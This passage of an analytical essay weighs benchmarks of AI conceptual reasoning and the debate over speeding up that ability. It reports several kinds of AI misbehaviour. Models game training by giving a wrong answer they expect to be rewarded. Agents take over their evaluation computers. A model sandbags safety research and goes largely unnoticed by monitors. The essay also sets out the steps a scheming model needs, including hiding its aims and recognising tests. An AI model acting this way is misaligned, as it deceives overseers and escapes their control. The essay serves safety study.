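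The rise also cannot continue for long on this scale. Extrapolating from the scores so far, Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that LMCA will start to saturate around August 2027, meaning that the best models will all score near its maximum and the test will no longer separate them. They are very uncertain about when ACCoRD will saturate. They plan to retire saturated tests, add new ones and perhaps change the weights. This plan is sensible, but a score of 80 on a revised index would not mean the same as 80 on the current one, and the trend line would need recalculating.

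### Tests from outside the team

The same people designed all three tests, wrote much of the material and supplied most of the expert opinion. Two independent studies from 2026 approach the problem differently, and each found a difficulty that could also affect the CRI.

A sample question from the moral argument test by Kierans and colleagues has three premises. The first is that if pleasure and pain were all that mattered, it would be irrational to refuse a machine that guarantees a lifetime of pleasure cut off from reality. The second is that refusing is not irrational, and the third is that refusing makes sense because things like friendship and knowledge are valuable in themselves. The model has to supply the conclusion that pleasure is not the only thing valuable in itself.

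The researchers wondered whether the low scores of the twelve models they tested reflected poor reasoning. They read Claude Opus 4.5's written reasoning to see whether it was refusing to engage with moral theories, and found that it stuck to the task but lost points for the form of its answers. The score, F1, combines the share of the model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers that it found. If a model lists four possible conclusions, including the only correct one, these shares are 1/4 and 1, so its F1 is 2 × 0.25 × 1 / (0.25 + 1) = 0.4. A model that named only the correct conclusion would get 1. Models also got no credit for splitting a conclusion such as "deception and breaking promises are wrong" into two statements, although the two halves together were right.

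The researchers then changed the task in ways that had nothing to do with moral reasoning, using five newer models.

| Change to the task | Examples of the effect on F1 |
|---|---|
| State how many premises to give | Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 0.46 to 0.60, DeepSeek V4 Pro from 0.52 to 0.68 |
| Ask for only the most likely conclusion | GPT-5.1 rose to 0.67, Gemini 3.1 Pro fell to 0.20 |
| Remove the source text | GPT-5.1 rose from 0.54 to 0.68 when the prompt named the moral theory |
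| Explain what counts as an argument | Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 0.46 to 0.56, GPT-5.1 from 0.59 to 0.66 |

Several of these changes moved a model's score by more than 0.12, the gap between the best and worst of the original twelve models. Each of the five models scored between 0.65 and 0.68 with its best format, but these scores are inflated because the researchers picked the best format for each model afterwards. When they gave all five the same improved instructions, the average rose from 0.51 to 0.58, and GPT-5.1 still led by about 0.09, almost entirely because it scored higher on finding conclusions. The models may therefore really differ, but Kierans and colleagues do not want to rely on the size of the difference until they have checked their grading model against answers from all the models.

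The most worrying result for measuring reasoning came from removing the source text. The models could often still supply a conclusion, perhaps partly because they remembered the arguments, which are well known. A model could also have read some of LMCA's published positions, along with the standard objections, during pretraining. It is less likely to have seen the ratings, because the dataset is not public.

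AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test on material no model could have remembered. A Princeton-based team asked the researchers behind two unpublished AI papers for their main research questions, then gave those questions to leading AI agents, with thousands of dollars for computing and six days to produce a paper of their own. The original researchers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

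Much of AI research is normal science in Carlsmith's sense, because experiments can settle a lot of it. But researchers can't settle by experiment which idea deserves another week of work, and the agents judged this badly. They proposed directions that impressed the reviewers, then dropped them after quick tests on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed direction after that. Both finished with more than half of their budget for AI services unspent.

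The agents also had AI tools that reviewed their drafts, and these reviews raised many of the objections that the human reviewers made later. The critiques were good, but the agents only added caveats to their findings and carried on. A high LMCA score would show that a model can recognise a good objection, but not that it will revise its position in response.

The evidence is also thin because it covers only two papers. The reviewers knew that the work came from an AI, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. The team is known for doubting that AI research will soon automate itself, though it recruited collaborators who disagreed and reported where they differed. Some, for example, thought that the agents lacked creativity, while others thought that they had become locked into an early view and could not make use of feedback. The result also depends on the software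 that managed the agents' time and tools, so a better set-up might produce better papers from the same model. Finally, a verdict of "reject" on two papers is a very coarse measure of progress, because a model could improve a great deal before any reviewer said "accept".

### A checklist for a claimed gain

Suppose a company announces that a new training method raised its model's CRI from 70 to 74. If each score has a margin of error of 2.1, the margin on the difference is about 3.0 (2.1 × √2), so the 4-point gain is probably not luck. Testing both versions on the same questions would usually narrow the margin. Four checks would help show whether the reasoning has improved.

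1. Use positions that the model has not trained on. Holding back some critiques is not enough if the model has trained on other critiques of the same position, because the earlier ratings show how the expert reads that position. It is better to hold back whole positions, and better still to write new ones, since a model may remember published arguments. The developers should also use the held-back set only once. If they try 20 training recipes that make no difference and report the best result, the chance that at least one looks like a significant improvement is about 40% (1 − 0.975²⁰).

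2. Rewrite the text, and change the format of the task as well. The trained Qwen judge kept its advantage when researchers reworded the critiques, which was a good sign. In the moral argument test, though, it was the instructions that moved the scores. A trained model should therefore keep its lead when the prompt uses a different rating scale or asks for a different number of answers. The untrained version should also get the full rubric and some rated examples in its prompt, in case training only taught the scoring rules.

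3. Bring in raters who did not write the rubric or settle their differences with those who did. They should not know which critiques or ratings came from the trained model, unlike the reviewers in the Princeton study. It would help to include philosophers who are known to disagree with the original raters about the conclusions. If the gain appears only against Emery Cooper's ratings, the model may have learned to predict her, and if it appears against all of them, a shared leaning is a less likely explanation.

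4. Test the model's other abilities and its opinions before and after. Dhoot and colleagues did this with LMCA, DTBench, general knowledge and graduate-level science questions, and they included control runs in which they trained the same models on different character descriptions. The controls turned out to be important. One measure of how coherent a model's preferences are fell in both Qwen models, but it fell about as much in the control runs, so the researchers blamed the training process and not the caution they were trying to teach. They also found a side effect that they had not aimed for, since all four models came to prefer immediate rewards more strongly. For training in conceptual reasoning, DTBench's attitude questions would be a useful addition. If a model's answers there swing towards the raters' own views while its LMCA score on new positions stays put, the training has passed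 on opinions. If science and mathematics scores rise as much as the CRI does, the method has made a better model in general, which may be welcome but is a different claim.

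## Whether this ability should be advanced ahead of others

A developer whose training method passed all four checks would still have to decide whether to use it. Some people who work on AI safety want models to get better at conceptual reasoning as soon as possible, ahead of their other abilities, which is a form of differential acceleration. Others think this would make AI more dangerous.

Caspar Oesterheld's Acorn team at Redwood Research works on improving conceptual reasoning. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought, a research organisation, have asked for better strategic reasoning. In *Define measure and improve reasoning qualities*, weyxie also wants better reasoning but found no explanation from either group of why it would help safety researchers more than it would help a misaligned AI (one whose aims conflict with its developers') take control. *A basic case for differentially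 accelerating conceptual reasoning capabilities* (2026) argues that it would help safety researchers more. On 27 November 2026, williawa published a reply arguing the opposite.

### Why supporters want it early

The argument for advancing this ability first rests on the claim that much safety work is conceptual. Researchers have to plan for AI systems more capable than any person, and no past case is close enough to serve as a guide. Cooper and colleagues also mention preventing catastrophic failures of cooperation that involve AI. For example, two rival governments might each let an AI negotiate for them, and someone would have to decide beforehand whether such an AI should ever carry out a threat. A disaster might be the first evidence that the decision was wrong. How much safety work is like this is disputed, since Carlsmith thinks people can check a lot of alignment research by experiment.

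The next premise is that ordinary training leaves models weakest at questions whose answers cannot be checked, because trainers reward what they can check. The gap may be growing. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, while scores on the Redwood team's conceptual tests had risen at a roughly steady rate. The two measures use different scales, so the comparison is loose.

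Being hard to check also can't be the only thing that makes a task hard for models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that AI agents at the company completed research tasks on their own 79% of the time when monitoring training runs, 35% when launching them and 25% when writing the code that runs finished models. Programmers can test that code fairly thoroughly, yet it had the lowest rate of the three.

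An invented example shows why supporters care about timing. Suppose that 200 people work on a conceptual safety problem. AIs that can do the same work arrive in month 24 and do as much each month as 1,000 people. AIs that can cause a catastrophe arrive in month 28. A deliberate effort brings the helpful AIs forward by six months but also brings the dangerous ones forward by two. The helpful AIs then have eight months to work instead of four, which adds 4,000 person-months. The 200 people lose two months, or 400 person-months.

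If the effort had also brought the dangerous AIs forward by six months, the people would have lost 1,200 person-months and gained nothing. The benefit therefore depends on advancing the helpful ability by more than the dangerous ones. It also depends on how much of the AIs' work people can use. If they could rely on only a tenth of it, the extra 4,000 person-months would be worth 400, and the effort would just break even.

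*A basic case for differentially accelerating conceptual reasoning capabilities* acknowledges that better conceptual reasoning would also speed up scheming, in which a model hides aims its developers would reject so that it can pursue them later. The post calls this "a much more important downside than the effect on timelines", but argues that the expected benefit to safety is larger.

### AIs that persuade well and philosophise badly

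Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI and philosophy, worries about AIs that become very persuasive while remaining poor philosophers. People change their moral and political views partly by hearing arguments, and AIs may soon supply many of those arguments. Suppose a persuasive AI convinces most voters that digital minds cannot suffer. If this is false, no experiment will reveal the error, and people may go on building and mistreating digital minds indefinitely.

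The discussion in *Anti-Slop Interventions?* describes a similar problem, "convincingness outpacing truthfulness", and attributes it to training methods that draw out sycophancy and motivated reasoning. It reports that many people expected reasoning models to reverse the trend, but that experience so far suggested otherwise. This was one participant's impression, not a measurement, but it fits the studies in which a model learned to please its judge without giving better answers.

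Dai's worry is a reason to want better philosophers, but it also counts against some ways of getting them. Training a leading model on its own ratings of its arguments, as De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues did with a small model, could make the problem worse. The case for acceleration therefore depends on finding a training method that improves judgement more than persuasion. So far, the main evidence that such a method exists is the Qwen judge, which only rates arguments.

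*Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (Carlsmith, 2026) gives a different reason to care about philosophical ability. AIs will meet situations unlike anything in their training and will have to work out how familiar concepts apply there. Suppose developers train an AI sales assistant never to deceive anyone, and it can later predict that a customer who reads three true statements in a certain order will draw a false conclusion. Its training doesn't settle whether using that order would be deception, so it has to decide.

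Philosophers handle such cases by comparing their intuitions about particular examples with general principles, and revising whichever seems less secure until they agree. Sometimes they change a practice instead of extending it, as when someone who saw nothing wrong with eating meat decides that it is wrong. By "human-like" philosophy, Carlsmith means the kind that people would endorse on reflection. He rejects the more demanding idea that an AI's values must be exactly right because it will rule the world.

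Carlsmith distinguishes the capability to do this philosophy from the disposition to do it. He thinks sufficiently advanced AIs will probably gain the capability by default, though getting it earlier might matter, and he is more concerned about disposition. The sales assistant might write an excellent essay on deception when asked, but never think about the question while selling. This weakens the case for acceleration, because a higher LMCA score shows only how well a model judges arguments when asked to. He also suspects that ethics is harder to evaluate than other conceptual research, and that good answers may depend on specifically human attitudes.

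In a related proposal, Dai suggested that AIs with a better understanding of strategy might see that letting AI rapidly improve itself is too dangerous and help people arrange a pause. Dai also warned that a misaligned AI could use the same understanding to take over.

### Why weak reasoning may be keeping models safe

williawa makes that danger the centre of the case against. Current AIs are already somewhat misaligned, on this view, and what mostly stops their misalignment from turning into scheming is the set of weaknesses that supporters want to fix. Christiano's warning about models that cheat for high scores gives some support to the starting point.

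Scheming might need conceptual reasoning. A model would have to notice that it has lasting aims, realise that training could change them, and conclude that it can protect them by behaving as its developers want for now. It would also have to judge whether a given situation is a test and whether waiting is better than acting. It cannot learn much of this by trial and error, because developers would probably retrain or delete a model that they caught trying. A model can cheat on a coding task without any of these steps, because it only needs to know which trick passes the tests.

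If acceleration supplied the missing steps, williawa argues, coherently misaligned agents would arrive sooner, both in absolute terms and relative to other abilities. People would then get less help from AIs on narrower tasks. For example, if a model schemed, developers might have to restrict it before they had used it to find security holes or run routine safety experiments.

The effort could also defeat its own purpose. Conceptual work is the hardest for people to check, so it loses most of its value once they cannot trust whoever did it. In the invented example, suppose people could rely on half of the AIs' work without the effort but only a fifth with it, because stronger reasoners are more likely to scheme. Four months of work at one half is worth 2,000 person-months. Eight months at one fifth is worth 1,600, and the people have lost another 400. The effort would leave them 800 person-months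 worse off, even though it doubled the time available.

How likely this is depends on what current models do when they reason about their own situation. *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) collects "sparks of scheming", elements of scheming that are not yet coherent or insidious enough to count as the real thing. The Chinese model GLM-5.3 considered how its behaviour during training would affect later versions of itself. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 recognised that the published answer to a training question was wrong but suspected that giving it would be rewarded. It reasoned that training would penalise an honest answer relative to the expected one, and sometimes chose to give the expected answer for the score.

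These models had noticed that training shapes them and acted on that knowledge, which is one of the steps scheming requires. But their aims were mostly ones developers would approve of. GLM-5.3 chose to behave well because it worried that "dishonest hacks could poison training data", and it described resisting shutdown as a pattern that training must not reinforce.

It isn't obvious that a better reasoner in Fable 5.2's position would have been more dangerous. It might have seen that nobody would correct the answer key unless someone pointed out the mistake. Or it might have reached the same decision and left its reasons out of the written reasoning that developers could read.

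Supporters also reply that models' weakness at conceptual reasoning is only a temporary protection, since models have been improving at it without any special effort. They add that if scheming is coming anyway, it may be safer for it to appear first in models that are still mediocre at hacking and persuasion, where people can catch and study it. Those who agree with williawa can answer that a strong conceptual reasoner would also be harder to catch.

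Weak judgement has dangers of its own. Taylor (2026, *Misguided power-seeking*) argues that training can give models a tendency to seek power that serves no further plan. A model may be excellent at tasks with a clear result, such as breaking into computers, but unable to judge whether a break-in would help it achieve anything. It could then carry out a dangerous attack as part of a plan that had no chance of working. Taylor expects this risk to arrive earlier than the risk from AIs that seek power rationally, and recommends limiting the options that models have.

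In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the group of computers that ran their evaluation, in what became known as the Hugging Face hack. Christiano says the incident followed nearly the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. The main things missing were that the agents did not come to see people as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely. Taylor could point out that the agents still did real damage without a grand plan. williawa could reply that better conceptual reasoning might supply the two missing elements.

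I expect both to be right about different models, because weak judgement makes reckless accidents more likely and strong judgement in a model with bad aims makes a deliberate attempt more likely to work.

### Whether training in philosophy would spread

Both sides make assumptions about transfer, meaning how far training in one skill improves another. The economist Robin Hanson discusses this in the Overcoming Bias post *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* (2026). People who learn mathematics well tend to learn other hard things well, so a country could sensibly give its best mathematics students its most important jobs. But a country that trained people mainly in mathematics would not get rich, because the training would help them too little in other professions. A correlation between two abilities does not show that teaching one improves the other.

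The same caution applies to models. Models that are stronger overall judge arguments better, but this could be because their developers improved many things at once. Some kinds of transfer strengthen the case for accelerating this ability, and others weaken it.

| Training in | improves | Effect on the case for acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and code | Conceptual reasoning | Weaker, because ordinary training already supplies the ability |
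| Philosophical arguments | Planning safety research | Stronger, because this is the intended benefit |
| Philosophical arguments | Choosing which AI experiments to run | Weaker, because AI progress speeds up generally |
| Philosophical arguments | Scheming | Weaker, because people can trust less of the work |

The case for advancing this ability first holds only if training models in philosophical arguments improves safety planning much more than it improves AI research or scheming. But safety planning and AI research probably require many of the same skills. A safety researcher choosing between two vague proposals has to weigh arguments before the results come in, and so does an AI company employee choosing between two vague ideas for a new training method. Step-by-step prompting is also a discouraging precedent, because researchers found that it improved models' answers to many kinds of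 question, and it then helped inspire the training of reasoning models. A technique that improved models' philosophical reasoning might likewise be used to improve other abilities.

williawa, however, thinks conceptual reasoning is almost independent of general capability and of the skills a takeover would require. This is closer to what supporters believe than to weyxie's view that reasoning is useful for safety and takeover alike. The two objections to acceleration therefore pull against each other. The more independent the ability is, the less its improvement would speed up AI in general, and the easier it would be to make models better at it without making them better hackers.

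### Whether companies would supply it anyway

Ordinary commercial pressure might produce good conceptual reasoners without special effort. Carlsmith says companies also struggle to evaluate AI's work when automating AI research and other sciences, so he expects them to put a lot of effort into solving the problem. But he notes that mistakes in those fields may do less harm, and that a solution might come only after AI has begun to speed up its own development, leaving much less time for safety work. Parts of alignment research may also be harder to evaluate than anything companies need for their products.

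Customers also reward only what they can notice. A drug company that backs the wrong project on an AI's advice will eventually find out, but a government that takes bad advice about the moral status of digital minds may never find out, so it will tend to prefer whichever adviser sounds most convincing. Commercial pressure should therefore produce practical research judgement more reliably than good philosophy, and might widen the gap that worries Dai.

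Demand has not yet been enough in many fields, if Hanson is right that AI is gaining little traction in most jobs outside mathematics and coding. The rise in the conceptual test scores is evidence to the contrary. If the leading models nearly reach the ceiling on LMCA around August 2027, as Cooper and colleagues loosely expect, a deliberate effort could bring that forward by months at most. But judging short critiques is easier than deciding how to govern advanced AI, and companies could supply the first ability long before the second.

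### Doing the checkable research first

Carlsmith would instead first automate the alignment research that people can check by experiment or proof, then use that automated research to make the conceptual part safer to automate. His intermediate goal, following Jan Leike, is an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. People could still supervise it. Carlsmith thinks building an alignment MVP is easier than building a safe superintelligence directly, and that anyone who could build the superintelligence could also build the MVP.

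Much of the early work would be on evaluation. For example, AI researchers could train a model on questions that people can grade, then test it on harder ones whose answers the experimenters know but the graders do not. By repeating this with thousands of models and subjects, they could learn when good behaviour on the easy questions predicts good behaviour on the hard ones. They could run similar numbers of experiments on debate rules, tools for inspecting a model's internals and ways of detecting scheming. Anyone who later relied on an AI's conceptual work would then know much more about when to trust it.

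Carlsmith leaves open how widely such methods would work. He finds it hard to see them helping average crowd workers evaluate new research in string theory. In philosophy, the experimenters would also have no answers of their own to compare with the graders' verdicts.

Companies are already automating much of the research whose results can be checked. OpenAI estimates that agents completed 46% of its two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October 2026, up from 23% in March, and that the figure for four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. People remain central to the work, perhaps partly because agents choose research directions poorly, as those in the Princeton-based study did. Supporters of acceleration can fairly say that even experimental research needs some of the judgement Carlsmith would leave until later.

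Scheming is the larger threat to Carlsmith's plan. A scheming model might do good work on making AI more capable but deliberately bad work on making it safe, which researchers call sandbagging, so its record in one field would not show how it would perform in the other. OpenAI has seen a milder version, with no sign of a plan to take power. The company's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items on coding tasks when the work was described as safety research, and about 16% when it was described as capabilities research. The drop was linked to the model's ethical doubts, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. These tasks had gradable results, so checkable research is not automatically safe to hand over to AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, urges caution for this reason in a statement that Zvi quotes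 in *Being Against Handoverism*. He calls AI an incredibly valuable tool for alignment research but says people may not be able to trust its work.

If williawa is right that better conceptual reasoning makes models scheme earlier, Carlsmith's order has an extra advantage, because models would do most of the checkable work while they were still poor schemers. But the two plans overlap. Training the Qwen judge was checkable research on a conceptual ability, since the researchers could measure the judge's ranking error, and Carlsmith also wants to automate conceptual research. His order would delay only the use of such judges to make the leading models as strong as possible.

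### Which disagreements experiments could settle

Transfer to other abilities is the easiest question to study. Developers could train one copy of a model on rated arguments and another copy on something unrelated for the same length of time, then compare the two on planning safety projects, choosing AI experiments, programming and hacking. If the first copy improved at safety planning and little else, supporters of advancing this ability first would have much better evidence than they have now. If it improved at everything, the plan would be closer to ordinary AI development with a different motive.

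The same two copies could help test williawa's main claim. Researchers could record how often each one tries to influence its own training, behaves differently when it thinks nobody is watching, or hides poor work. If the copy trained on arguments did these things more often, that would be strong evidence for the claim. Finding no difference would be harder to interpret, because a better reasoner may also be better at recognising a test. Researchers could partly address this problem by giving both copies a harmless hidden aim and checking whether the copy trained on arguments pursued it more deliberately.

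It may become clear whether companies will develop this ability without outside help only when it is too late to act on the answer. Experiments are unlikely to show in advance how much of the remaining safety work is conceptual, or whether a wiser model with bad aims would reconsider those aims or pursue them more skilfully. These are themselves conceptual questions. People could ask a model, but a misaligned model might have a stake in the answer.
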